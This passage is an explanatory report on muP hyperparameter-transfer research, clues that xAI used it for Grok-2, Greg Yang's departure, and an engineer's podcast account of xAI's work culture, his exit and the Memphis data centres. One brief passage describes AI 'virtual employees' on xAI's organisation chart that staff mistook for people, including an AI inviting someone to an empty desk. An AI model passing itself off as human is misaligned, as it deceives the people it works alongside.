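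Yang and colleagues then compared muTransfer with direct tuning on a German-to-English translation model with 40 million parameters. With the same amount of computing, they could try either five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median score on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, was 35.33 with muTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The gap was larger at the 25th percentile, where the scores were 35.27 and 33.62. When they copied settings from the small model without muP, training diverged.

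A more demanding test used BERT-large, the larger version of a language model that Google introduced in 2018, which has about 350 million parameters. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, training each for a tenth as many steps as the full model. The whole search used about as much computation as training BERT-large once.

The resulting model had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned version with published settings. It was also slightly more accurate on the main version of MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 87.0 per cent against 86.3. The same search supplied the settings for BERT-base, a smaller model with 110 million parameters. Copying the settings without muP again made training diverge at both sizes.

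Microsoft worked with OpenAI on the largest test, where the target was a version of **GPT-3** with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4096. For the search, the team reduced the width to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. One of the OpenAI authors was Igor Babuschkin, who later co-founded xAI with Yang.

They ran 467 trials on the small model, 350 of them on 4 billion tokens of text and 117 on 16 billion. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The full model trained on 300 billion tokens. Since the computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the cost of the search relative to the full training run was about

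40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

The paper rounds this to 7 per cent, which is extra compute on top of the full training run. That was enough for hundreds of trials, whereas a single extra run of the large model would have added 100 per cent.

The tuned model beat the original GPT-3 of the same size on most tests and roughly matched a version twice as large, with 13 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, the tuned model scored 72.0 per cent without worked examples, compared with 67.4 for the original and 70.9 for the larger version. It did worse than the original on some tests, such as LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. There it scored 74.7 per cent when given several examples, compared with 79.1 for the original.

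Better hyperparameters may not explain the whole improvement. The new model used relative attention, which accounts for the distance between words, while the original used absolute positions. For a fair comparison, the team had meant to retrain a model with the original settings and relative attention, but discovered after the experiments that they had used absolute attention by mistake. The new model also needed more precise 32-bit arithmetic, because training with 16-bit numbers kept diverging. In the abstract of a later talk for DataSig, Yang wrote that the comparison with the larger GPT-3 came "with some asterisks".

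The translation and BERT experiments are clearer evidence that muP itself matters, because they directly compare it with copying settings under standard scaling. The GPT-3 result mainly shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller could produce a very good large model.

The researchers also used the method in reverse. A standard language model with about 6 billion parameters had repeatedly become unstable midway through training. They translated its settings to a model with 100 million parameters, reproduced the instability there and fixed it by retuning the small model. This let them investigate the fault without more failed runs at full size.

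### Which settings do not transfer

The paper lists regularisation settings as the main exception. Regularisation discourages a network from memorising its training examples. Two methods are dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero. The right amount depends on the quantity of training data as well as the model's size. muP adjusts only for width, so it cannot determine the right amount.

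This matters most in fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a small set of examples, which makes memorisation a greater risk. In the BERT experiments, Yang and colleagues used muTransfer for pretraining but chose the fine-tuning settings by hand. They also cautioned that settings found for one kind of data or task may not suit another.

The theory covers changes in width for settings that do transfer, such as the learning rate and its schedule. In experiments, the researchers found they could usually also change the number of layers, the batch size, and the length of the text passages and of training. For language models, they suggested minimums for the small model of about 256 for width, four layers, 32 passages per batch, 128 tokens per passage and 5,000 training steps.

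Depth, the number of layers, was the least reliable of these. The best spread of starting weights did not transfer well between shallow and deep networks. Transfer across depth generally failed in Transformers that use post-layernorm, an older arrangement that rescales values after each block of layers instead of before it.

Yang and three co-authors returned to depth in *Tensor Programs VI* (2023). They found a version of muP that works across depth for networks with one layer in each block. Transformer blocks have at least two layers. Yang wrote on his homepage that, for such blocks, the team found "fundamental limitations" in every scaling of this kind.

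## How much of this expertise did xAI lose with Yang?

xAI probably lost very little of the method itself. Yang and his co-authors had published muP's rules and code years earlier, and other companies were using versions of it before he stepped down. It would be harder to replace what he knew about training Grok, or his ability to work out new theory when existing rules failed, but little about either is public. Research from 2025 and 2026 also suggests that muP works for somewhat different reasons than its inventors thought, and in one large test a simpler method did better.

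### muP outside xAI

muP has become "a cornerstone of efficient training at scale", wrote Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*. The researchers, from Amazon and the Swiss university EPFL, listed several language models whose developers had published their training recipes and used variants of muP. They include Cerebras-GPT (2023), MiniCPM (2024) and Cohere's Command A (2025). Cerebras, a chipmaker, also published a practitioner's guide to muP in 2024.

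Falcon-H1, another model on the list, is a less clear case. Its developers tuned 35 multipliers for different parts of the network, in models of up to 34 billion parameters. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the developers did this to stabilise training and improve performance, not to copy learning rates from small models to large ones.

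There is less evidence for companies that keep their training methods secret. For Llama 4, Meta used an internal technique called MetaP, which Kosson and colleagues give as a likely example of similar learning-rate scaling. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the muTransfer paper, though that doesn't prove OpenAI used the method for GPT-4. But OpenAI staff had worked on the GPT-3 experiment, so they already knew how to apply the method without Yang.

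### Clues in Grok-2

xAI released the weights of Grok-2 in August 2025, but no training code and no information about the training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*. xAI published instructions for running the model on eight graphics processors. Outsiders can therefore use Grok-2, but they have to infer how xAI trained it. One source of clues is its configuration file, a short list of the network's dimensions and fixed settings, and Kosson and colleagues think these settings suggest that xAI used muP.

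Two of the numbers support this. Grok-2 is 8,192 units wide. It multiplies its word embeddings by about 90.5, which is √8192, and its final output by 0.5. The first Grok model was 6,144 units wide and used multipliers of about 78.4, which is √6144, and 0.577. For both models, the output multiplier equals

√(2048 ÷ width)

This matches one way of writing muP, in which engineers start the output weights with a variance of 1/n, as in standard scaling, and then multiply the output by a number proportional to 1/√n. The output then starts at the same size as with muP's usual variance of 1/n². xAI may therefore have scaled its first two models from a common reference width of 2,048.

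This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Multiplying embeddings by the square root of the width predates muP, and the Grok-2 file doesn't include learning rates, which are the most important part of muP. The file also doesn't show which method xAI used for Grok 3 or Grok 4.

If xAI used muP, the rules were presumably part of its training software and would have stayed there when Yang left. The company could still have lost informal knowledge, such as which variants its researchers had tried and rejected, or why they had chosen a particular setting.

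### Yang's role at xAI

Public descriptions of Yang's job are very short. Fortune (2023) listed him in November 2023 as "Mathematician at xAI". After six of the twelve founders had left, Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) described the teams that Tony Wu and Kyle Kosic had run, but identified Yang by his previous employer, Microsoft.

muP is mainly useful in pretraining, and Manuel Kroiss led that team, according to The Next Web (2026). In an organisation chart last updated in November 2025, Wayt (2025), in *xAI*, named Wu and Guodong Zhang as two of the company's most important figures, both promoted by Musk that year. So there is no public sign that Yang ran a large team, but a researcher can be important without one, especially if colleagues come to him with problems they cannot solve.

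One of the few accounts of Yang's work with other staff comes from Sulaiman Ghori, who said in his January podcast interview that Yang had helped him find a role at xAI. Besides doing research, Yang apparently helped place new people, though one anecdote does not show how often.

xAI had also lost another expert on the method in August 2025, when Igor Babuschkin, Yang's co-author on the 2022 muTransfer paper, left. Within about five months, both men were gone from their full-time jobs. Yang's informal advisory role softened the loss, since colleagues could presumably still ask him questions.

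### What weight decay does

The value of Yang's expertise also depends on how well muP works in modern training. muP's learning-rate rules assume that a layer's weight updates align closely with its inputs, and that its random starting weights do not.

Kosson and colleagues tested how long this remains true. They trained networks with up to about 1 billion parameters and a width of 2048 on 20 billion tokens, basing them on LLaMA, Meta's openly released language model. Throughout training, they measured how closely the weights and the updates lined up with the inputs.

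At the start of training, the updates were much better aligned than the weights, and the difference was greater in wider networks, as muP assumes. But for most of training, weights and updates were about equally well aligned, whatever the network's width.

The researchers think large batches are an important reason. Each update combines gradients from many tokens. A token's own contribution lines up with its input, but those of unrelated tokens point in roughly random directions. In a simplified calculation with B tokens in a batch and C inputs to a layer, the random part is about √(B/C) times as large as the token's own part. The experiments used batches of 1,048,576 tokens and layers with at most 6,144 inputs, which makes the random part at least 13 times as large.

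muP's theory instead lets the width grow without limit, so that C is much larger than B. Its assumption still holds briefly in real training because, at first, different tokens tend to push the weights in similar directions.

Kosson and colleagues found that later in training, learning rates transfer mainly because of weight decay. In PyTorch's version of AdamW, the usual form of Adam for language models, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a weight-decay setting. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth caused by updates. From then on, the size of each update relative to the weights depends on the square root of that product.

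When muP lowers the learning rate for a wider network, engineers can either leave the weight-decay setting alone or raise it to keep the product of the two constant. The second option is called independent weight decay. The table shows both options for a network 16 times as wide as the one used for tuning, with illustrative starting values.

| | Small network | Wide network, unchanged setting | Wide network, independent weight decay |
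|---|---|---|---|
| Adam learning rate, hidden weights | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Weight-decay setting | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Shrinkage per step | 0.04% | 0.0025% | 0.04% |
| Relative size of later updates | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

muP's theory calls for the smaller relative updates in the middle column. In the experiments, however, learning rates transferred well only with independent weight decay, which keeps later updates the same relative size at every width. Several other groups had already found that this version worked better, but Kosson and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to point out that it contradicts muP's own scaling.

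On this account, muP's main practical benefit is to keep updates small at the start. It works like an extra warm-up, a period in which the learning rate rises gradually. The researchers could sometimes replace muP with an exponential warm-up, but this could need tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Extending the ordinary linear warm-up from 10 to 50 per cent of training worked less well than muP.

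Kosson and colleagues called muP with independent weight decay "perfectly valid and practical". Their results mean, however, that someone who knew only the 2022 scaling rules could get poor transfer on a long training run. The remedy was public before Yang stepped down, so xAI did not need him for it.

### Is there a simpler method?

muP may contain more rules than engineers need. For Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, the main question was which of its changes actually helped. They trained GPT-style models with up to about 1 billion parameters and tested all 16 combinations of four differences between muP and a standard setup. In their standard setup, the learning rate of every layer fell in proportion to width.

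Almost all of muP's advantage came from keeping the embedding layer's learning rate constant as the network widens. When Kalra and Barkeshli made that one change to the standard setup, learning rates transferred about as well as they did with full muP. When they lowered the embedding layer's learning rate in a muP model, training became unstable again.

In further tests, lowering the embedding layer's learning rate early in a muP run left the final loss about 0.1 to 0.2 higher. Raising it early in a standard run removed the instability and improved the result.

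This makes muP simpler but does not show that Yang was wrong. The constant rate is one of his own rules, and his team noticed in 2022 that embeddings learn slowly in wide standard models. An engineer who understood this result could get much of the benefit without the rest of muP.

Kalra and Barkeshli partly disagreed with Kosson and colleagues about weight decay. In their experiments, weight decay made the loss easier to predict but could not by itself fix an unstable setup, and some very stable setups transferred well without it. With a fixed number of training steps, it also worsened the loss they projected for very wide models. They used only one dataset, and they ran each configuration once, so small differences between setups may be due to chance.

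A more direct challenge came in January 2026, the month Yang stepped down. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared muTransfer with a formula for choosing a single learning rate for the whole network. The comparison used mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

To find the formula, the researchers trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at several learning rates and fitted a curve to the results:

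learning rate = 38.4588 × N^(−0.2219) × D^(−0.3509)

Here N is the model's size and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the model's size lowers the recommended rate by about 14 per cent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22 per cent. The team's version of muTransfer also included rules from later research for the amount of data, depth and weight decay.

They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The formula gave better results than muTransfer at both sizes. They trained the 4-billion-parameter models on another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text while lowering the learning rate. The model that used the formula then scored 43.51 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 42.23 per cent for the muTransfer model. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, they scored 42.81 and 40.58 per cent respectively.

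Newer network designs may explain part of this. The models used QK-Norm, which rescales the queries and keys in attention and so limits how large their products can get. With it, the internal values that had blown up in wide standard networks in 2022 stayed under control. When the researchers left QK-Norm out of the calculation, the attention values blew up again.

Zhou and colleagues also found no useful gain from tuning the embedding layer's learning rate separately. Their experiment differed from Kalra and Barkeshli's, which seemed to show the opposite. They started from a single rate that already suited each model, while Kalra and Barkeshli tested how well a rate carried over from one width to another.

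The 12-billion-parameter comparison is closer to commercial pretraining than most academic tests, but it covers only one family of mixture-of-experts models. The muTransfer version also combined rules from several papers, any of which might have been a poor fit, and producing the formula required a search across four model sizes. The result is good evidence that a company can train large models well without muP, but not that muP is obsolete.

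### New theory without Yang

Other researchers have continued the theoretical work. Yang and his co-authors had not proved that learning rates transfer under muP. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gave the first proof for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Hayou, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, co-wrote *Tensor Programs VI* with Yang.

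The idea is easiest to see after one training step. The network's new output is a polynomial in the learning rate η:

new output = starting output + φ₁η + φ₂η² + … + φ_Lη^L

L is the number of trained layers, and the φ terms depend on the weights and the data. Under muP, the starting output and every term from η² onwards shrink towards zero as the network gets wider, while φ₁ approaches a fixed number. In a very wide network, the output is therefore proportional to η, and the best learning rate no longer depends on width.

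For a single training example whose inputs have an average squared size of 1, the best rate approaches 1/L, or 0.25 with four trained layers. The gap between the best rate at width n and this limit shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so making the network 100 times as wide cuts the gap to about a tenth. Under standard scaling, the best rate falls towards zero instead.

Hayou also proved that transfer continues after later steps, but only for ordinary gradient descent with a squared error and with the first and last layers left untrained. That is still far from a language model trained with AdamW. The proof shows that Yang's explanation can be made rigorous in a simple case, but it doesn't settle what happens in the long runs that Kosson and colleagues studied.

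New evidence also suggests that muP works where its theory does not apply. In October 2026, Seo and colleagues tested it on hybrids of Transformers and state-space models, which process text by repeatedly updating a compact memory. Some operations in state-space models break the mathematical conditions that Tensor Programs requires.

The original muP rules nevertheless gave the same best learning rate at widths of 256, 512 and 1024 in all seven designs tested, whereas under standard scaling the best rate changed with width in every design. Rules that other researchers had derived specifically for state-space models did not transfer as well. The tested rates were roughly a factor of three apart, so the tests could have missed smaller shifts, but a finer search found that rates close to the best one performed almost as well.

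The hybrids even failed the usual muP check of internal values at different widths. Seo and colleagues think Adam corrects the imbalance by adjusting the update to each weight separately. Removing weight decay made little difference, but they tested this over only 2,000 steps, too few to contradict Kosson and colleagues.

These results leave much for theorists to explain. They also show that xAI could benefit from new work on muP without employing its inventor, as long as outside researchers kept publishing it.

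### How replaceable was he?

Yang was fairly easy to replace as a user of muP, because a good pretraining engineer could learn the published rules. When he stepped down, xAI also still had Kroiss and Jimmy Ba, the co-inventor of Adam, but Ba left three weeks later.

Yang would be much harder to replace as a theorist. He had spent years building the mathematics behind Tensor Programs, and few people have comparable experience. That experience would matter most if a new Grok design behaved unexpectedly and the published research did not explain why. It is unknown how often that happened at xAI or whether Yang solved such problems.

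He may also have handed over some of his work before January, while he was ill. Bloomberg Law reported his new advisory role but mentioned no successor, which may mean that others had already taken over his duties or that he never held a post that needed filling.

The long wait for Grok 5 is poor evidence either way, because the engineering rewrite and the many other departures could also explain it. To measure the effect of Yang's departure, an outsider would need xAI's records of how it chose learning rates for Grok 3 and later models, how many large training runs failed before and after January 2026, and who fixed them.

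## What did Sulaiman Ghori say about working at xAI, and was he fired for it?

In an interview, Sulaiman Ghori described xAI as a company with few managers, hardly any fixed procedures and constant pressure to go faster, where one engineer might direct 20 AI agents. He spoke of it mostly with admiration. Four days after the interview came out, he announced that he had left. Many people assumed that xAI had fired him over the interview. The timing makes some connection likely, but neither side appears to have given a reason, and it is not established that xAI dismissed him.

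### The interview

Ghori joined xAI in March 2025. He worked on Ask Grok, a feature that lets people on X question the chatbot about a post, and then on Macrohard, the project to automate office work. In January 2026 he talked to Ti Morse on *Relentless*, Morse's podcast, whose guests are mostly founders and chief executives. Morse's listing titles the 71-minute episode "WTF is happening at xAI" and dates it 15 January, which settles a small disagreement among news reports.

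Ordinary engineers at AI companies don't usually talk so freely. Wayt and Holmes found the interview notable because outsiders rarely hear about the awkward moments when AI start-ups test their products on their own staff.

Two days after the release, liamzebedee (2026), a programmer who uses that name online, summarised the interview point by point in *Core Ideas*. The notes paraphrase the interview, but they predate Ghori's exit, so the later argument about his departure cannot have influenced them.

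Ghori knew some of what he described only second-hand. He talked about the 122-day construction of xAI's Colossus supercomputer, but xAI brought the first part into service in 2024, before he arrived. He had more direct knowledge of how engineers worked in 2025, especially on his own team.

### Three layers and no induction

xAI had three layers, as Ghori explained it. At the bottom were "individual contributors", the industry's term for staff who manage nobody. Above them came the co-founders and other managers, and above them Musk. Ghori thought that information got worse each time it passed through a manager, so the company kept the number of layers down.

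The drawback was that some managers had more than 100 people reporting to them. That fits a company with only about 300 staff besides its AI tutors. A manager with 100 reports would need 50 hours a week to spend half an hour with each of them.

New engineers received a laptop and a badge, but no formal induction, team or assigned task. Team boundaries were loose, and anyone could fix a bug in any part of the software and immediately merge the change into the shared code. Many software companies make a second engineer check each change before it is merged. If xAI often skipped that step, it saved time but probably let more mistakes through.

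Engineers with a good idea could build it and show it to others the same day, according to *Insider Secrets of xAI*, an AI-generated summary of the episode. According to liamzebedee's notes, proposals tended to get one of two answers, "no, that's dumb" or "why isn't it done already?" People who asked for responsibility had to deliver or leave.

xAI had almost no written documentation because the software changed too fast, and staff were trying to get Grok to write it automatically. In the meantime, they walked over to a colleague's desk and asked. Three people maintained the iPhone app, and even the sales staff were engineers. Interviewers deliberately included a wrong requirement to see whether the candidate would object.

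### Deadlines and nights at the office

Ghori said there were no due dates, because everything was due "yesterday". He recommended attempting a one-year project in a month. If it took two months, the team would still have finished six times faster than planned. This works when the original estimate had a lot of slack. The reported examples are nearly all successes, so it is less clear what happened to projects that did need a year.

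Musk moved from one emergency to the next. He commented on either broad strategy or small technical details, such as a system's response time, and he wanted experiments rather than opinions. He often ended meetings by asking how he could help. When xAI had a problem with Nvidia's technology, he could phone the company and get a software fix the next day that might otherwise have taken weeks of messages.

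Ghori recalled Musk offering an engineer a Tesla Cybertruck that same night if he could get a training run going on a set of new processors within 24 hours. The engineer won the bet, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human* (2026).

The office had sleeping pods and bunk beds for nights when a team was rushing to finish something. One group worked from a "war room" for more than four months, then outgrew it and moved into the gym. These details support Yang's statement that he had pushed himself hard at xAI, but they don't show how many people slept at the office, how often, or how long a normal week was.

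Ghori seems to have enjoyed working at xAI. He described his colleagues as "very nice and helpful" and said it was the first place where he had needed to work hard to keep up. But he was still an employee and was encouraging people to join his team at about that time, so he had a reason to make the job sound exciting. A colleague who had burned out might have described it very differently.

### AI agents as colleagues

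Ghori said xAI was rebuilding its core production APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses its systems, with "one person with like 20 agents". He thought the agents were doing the work well. *Engineer at Elon Musk’s xAI Departs After Spilling the Beans* quotes him and gives some independent support for his account. Earlier that month, the journalist Kylie Robison had reported that Anthropic had cut off xAI's access to its Claude models. Co-founder Tony Wu told his team to expect "a hit on productivity". So xAI's engineers did depend heavily on AI coding tools, including a competitor's, although this doesn't confirm the figure of 20.

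Ghori said xAI staff sometimes mistook AIs on the organisation chart for human colleagues. Several times, a colleague messaged him to ask whether someone who reported to him was away that day, when the "someone" was an AI, or what Ghori called "a virtual employee". Myers reported in *What Does the Future Hold After “Human Emulators”* that in other cases an AI invited a member of staff to its desk, and the person found nobody there.

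Myers also described the 20 agents as human emulators, Ghori's term for AI that works through a screen, keyboard and mouse. But Ghori's quoted remark was about agents rewriting software, a different and more common use of AI. The organisation-chart story shows that xAI tested virtual employees on staff who did not always know they were dealing with AI, but it is much weaker evidence of how much useful work the virtual employees did.

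### Was each commit worth $2.5 million?

eWeek quoted Ghori as telling Morse that "we did the math" and that xAI was at "about $2.5 million per commit to the main repo". A commit is a saved set of changes to a program's code, and a repo, or repository, stores the code and its history.

He probably meant the company's value divided by the number of commits its staff had made, though the quoted remarks don't include the calculation. At xAI's reported valuation of about $230 billion, that gives

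$230 billion ÷ $2.5 million = 92,000 commits

This total is believable. xAI was about 34 months old, so the average would be roughly 90 commits a day. For a staff of 300, that is about one commit per person every three days. The rate per person would have been higher when xAI was smaller, but programmers often make several commits a day. If Ghori was using the $200 billion valuation reported in September 2025, the total would be 80,000.

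The result is an average and a poor guide to what any piece of code is worth, because the valuation includes a lot that xAI's programmers did not create. Musk had priced X at $33 billion in the 2025 merger, and investors had just put in $20 billion. If the $230 billion valuation included the new money, subtracting both amounts leaves about $1.9 million per commit. That figure still includes the value of xAI's computer chips.

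The average can also change when the code does not. With 92,000 commits, the rise in valuation from $200 billion to $230 billion added about $326,000 to each one, including those made years earlier. An engineer who split one piece of work into ten commits would also raise its apparent value from $2.5 million to $25 million, even though the code would be the same.

liamzebedee lists a further step, in which five commits add $12.5 million of value in a day. This treats the average as if it were the value of the next commit. Some commits fix a spelling mistake, some introduce a fault that another commit has to remove, and a few may make a model much better. To value a particular commit, xAI would have to estimate how its income or costs would differ without it.

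xAI's revenue per commit was much smaller than Ghori's $2.5 million. If xAI's staff had made the 92,000 commits at a steady pace, they would have made about 32,000 of them in 2025. The company's revenue that year was $3.2 billion, or roughly $100,000 per commit, and its operating loss was $6.4 billion, or roughly $200,000 per commit. Most of Ghori's figure therefore reflected what investors expected xAI to earn later.

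The ratio does reflect how much investors were betting on a fairly small group of engineers. It could track that over time only if commits stayed about the same size, which is unlikely because AI agents can produce many commits with little effort. The average value per commit would then fall even if the company was getting more done.

### The exit

Morse released the episode on a Thursday. The following Monday, 19 January, Ghori wrote on X: "I have left xAI. Nothing but love to my former team and coworkers!" Tech Politics quotes the post and reports that he changed his profile to read "MACROHARD @xAI prev".

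Neither xAI nor Musk commented on the interview or the departure when Business Insider asked, and Ghori did not reply, according to Briefly's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk from the engineer*, which includes an extract from Business Insider's article. Ghori does not appear to have explained his exit publicly since.

The YouTube star MrBeast was among those who suggested a link between Ghori's departure and the podcast interview. The headline of IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* goes further than the evidence allows. *xAI Engineer Fired for Podcasting?*, from Members of Technical Staff, a podcast about San Francisco technology culture, asked whether Ghori had revealed secrets, failed to get approval for the interview, or planned it as a grand exit.

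### Dismissal, resignation or coincidence?

Pure coincidence is the least likely explanation. Even if half of xAI's engineers left every year, the chance that a particular engineer would announce leaving in a given four-day period would be below one per cent. But Ghori could have decided to leave before the interview was released. Morse must have recorded it before 15 January, though the recording date is not public. Ghori might already have been thinking of leaving then, and spoken more freely because of it.

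Besides the timing, two things suggest that Ghori was fired. He had publicly discussed the temporary land leases behind xAI's data centres, an unreleased product and a plan to rent computing power from parked Teslas, and a company could object to any of these disclosures. *Engineer at Elon Musk’s xAI Departs After Spilling the Beans* also points out that he had been encouraging people to join his team only days before he left. That would be odd for someone about to resign.

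xAI had also reacted to a much smaller disclosure before. Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on its human data team, published a list of the best AI models for coding that included Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released. xAI asked him to delete the post, although Musk had already acknowledged the model in public. De Kraker resigned instead, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to*. So at least one manager had been willing to confront an employee over something he had posted.

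De Kraker's case also shows that a departure may not fit neatly into "fired" or "resigned". An employee can resign because a manager has made staying impossible, or to avoid being dismissed. Ghori's phrase "I have left" would be accurate in all these situations.

The best evidence that Ghori resigned in the ordinary way is that he announced his departure himself, in friendly terms and without complaint. De Kraker, by contrast, said publicly what had gone wrong. But people who lose their jobs often write politely because they like their colleagues, want a reference or have signed an agreement with the company.

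xAI's silence is weak evidence for any explanation. Employers often refuse to discuss individual staff, whatever the reason for an exit. xAI and Musk also seem not to have disputed Ghori's claims in public, which might mean that the claims were accurate, or that a denial would have brought them more attention.

Ghori probably left because of something connected with the interview, but it is unclear whether he quit or xAI dismissed him. A written notice could settle this, because Section 1089 of California's Unemployment Insurance Code requires employers to give one to anyone they discharge or lay off, but not to someone who leaves voluntarily. If Ghori worked at xAI's Palo Alto offices and the company dismissed him, it should have given him one.

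### What the law protects

California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason. Section 2922 of the state's Labor Code makes a job with no fixed term "at will", so either side may end it. But other laws forbid dismissal for certain reasons.

The most relevant law is section 232.5 of the Labor Code. An employer may not make staff promise to keep quiet about their working conditions, and may not dismiss or punish someone for disclosing them. The section isn't limited to complaints or to conversations with colleagues, so it could cover a positive podcast interview. But it doesn't give employees the right to reveal trade secrets or other proprietary information without the employer's consent.

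Federal law would probably help Ghori less. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", even where there is no union. It can protect employees who talk publicly about pay or hours in order to improve them. Ghori gave his interview alone and mostly praised the company, so he would find it hard to show that he was acting with or for his colleagues. The Act also excludes supervisors, whom it defines by their authority over "other employees". Ghori would be excluded if he had enough authority over human employees, though virtual ones presumably don't count. An employee has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, so Ghori would have had until about the middle of July 2026.

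Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects whistleblowers who report to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They must reasonably believe that what they are reporting breaks the law. A podcast audience is none of these recipients, and Ghori offered his remark about temporary leases as an example of speed, not as a report of wrongdoing.

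Another former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, has a claim closer to that pattern. He alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety in developing Grok, and that it fired him in September 2025 before he could give a planned presentation on the subject to its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the lawsuit in June. By then, Kim headed a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). These are allegations, and they don't show how xAI treated Ghori.

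Confidentiality duties come from contracts and trade-secret law. Ghori's contract is not public. Under California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret must have economic value because it is not generally known, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The federal law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but this exception does not cover public disclosure.

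No court has ruled on the interview. Its main subjects would probably divide as follows.

| Subject | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Sleeping pods, deadlines, lack of induction, layers of management | Working conditions, with good protection under section 232.5 |
| AI colleagues on the organisation chart | Partly a working condition, partly information about an unreleased product |
| Value per commit | Hard to call a working condition, and possibly confidential if it reveals the number of commits |
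| Temporary data-centre leases | Business information, but not a trade secret if public records already showed it |
| Macrohard's technical targets and the plan to use parked Teslas | Product plans, which xAI could most easily defend as confidential if it had kept them secret |

If xAI did dismiss Ghori, whether it acted legally would therefore depend largely on which remarks it objected to. It could not lawfully fire him for describing the bunk beds, but it would have a much better defence if it fired him for revealing product plans or claiming to speak for the company without permission.

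## Were Ghori's accounts of the Memphis data centres and Macrohard right?

Sulaiman Ghori was broadly right on both subjects. xAI used temporary arrangements to power its data centres quickly, and Musk later confirmed the basic design of Macrohard. Some of Ghori's details are less reliable, especially those about land. The table covers the main claims in his January 2026 podcast interview.

| Claim | Verdict |
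|---|---|
| xAI built Colossus in 122 days | Fits the public dates, but the building already existed |
| The land leases were temporary at all the data centres | Unconfirmed for the first site, hard to reconcile with xAI's purchases of two later buildings |
| The permits used an exception made for carnivals | Unconfirmed |
| About 80 mobile generators supported the grid | Mobile generators confirmed, number unconfirmed |
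| Macrohard's agents work through screen, keyboard and mouse | Confirmed by Musk in March 2026 |
| xAI wanted to run a million of them, partly on parked Teslas | Believable as a plan, with no public sign of a launch |

### Temporary leases and carnivals

*Engineer at Elon Musk's xAI Departs After Spilling the Beans* has the fullest published quotation. In it, Ghori said the land lease was "technically temporary" for "all the data centers". He said this was the fastest way to get permits and start building, and he assumed the leases would become permanent. He said local and state governments had let xAI "modify this ground temporarily" using permits normally meant for things like carnivals.

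This confuses a lease, which is a contract with a landowner, with permission to build, which comes from a city or county. A short lease does not exempt a tenant from building rules. Many American local governments have a simpler procedure for temporary uses such as fairs, and xAI could have used one to begin groundwork while it waited for a full permit. But the press reports rely on Ghori's word and cite no lease or permit.

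Ghori was probably wrong to say "all the data centers". In March 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced that xAI had acquired a building of about a million square feet for its second Memphis site, Colossus 2. On 30 December 2025, about two weeks before the interview came out, Musk wrote on X that xAI had bought a third building. xAI could have owned the buildings and leased the land under them, but nobody seems to have suggested that it did.

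Ghori was not yet at xAI during the construction, so he may have been repeating a story he had heard at work. He may also have confused the land with the sites' gas turbines, which did depend on an exemption for temporary equipment.

The companies did not later treat Colossus as a short-lived site. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to use "all of the capacity of their Colossus data center", according to the programmer Simon Willison.

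### How fast, and on whose electricity?

Musk gave the figure of 122 days in early September 2024, when he announced that Colossus was online with 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors. That means work started at the beginning of May. The Chamber made the project public on 5 June, 88 days before the system came online, so the figure is plausible, although xAI is the only source for the first month. xAI spent the 122 days fitting out a former Electrolux appliance factory rather than constructing a new building, but that was still very fast for a computer of that size.

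Electricity was harder to get than floor space. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so the processors alone could need

100,000 × 700 watts = 70 megawatts

before cooling and other equipment. The local utility expected to be able to supply only about 50 megawatts that summer, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company for the region, did not approve a 150-megawatt supply until November 2024. Calling the generators a backup therefore understates their role. At first, xAI could not have run the whole system at full power without them.

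Ghori said they were also meant to stop training runs from destabilising the local grid. eWeek reports that he described roughly 80 mobile generators working alongside large battery packs. The problem is real, because thousands of processors calculate at the same moment, then pause together to exchange results. A data centre's demand can therefore jump or fall by many megawatts in a fraction of a second. Batteries can absorb those swings much faster than a turbine can speed up or slow down.

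The figure of 80 is harder to check. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which photographed the original site from the air in spring 2025, counted 35 turbines. Opponents later counted at least 27 at xAI's power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The two counts add up to 62, but xAI had removed some of the Memphis turbines by the time of the second. Ghori may have included smaller generators, or turbines that xAI had ordered but not yet installed.

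### The turbines and the law

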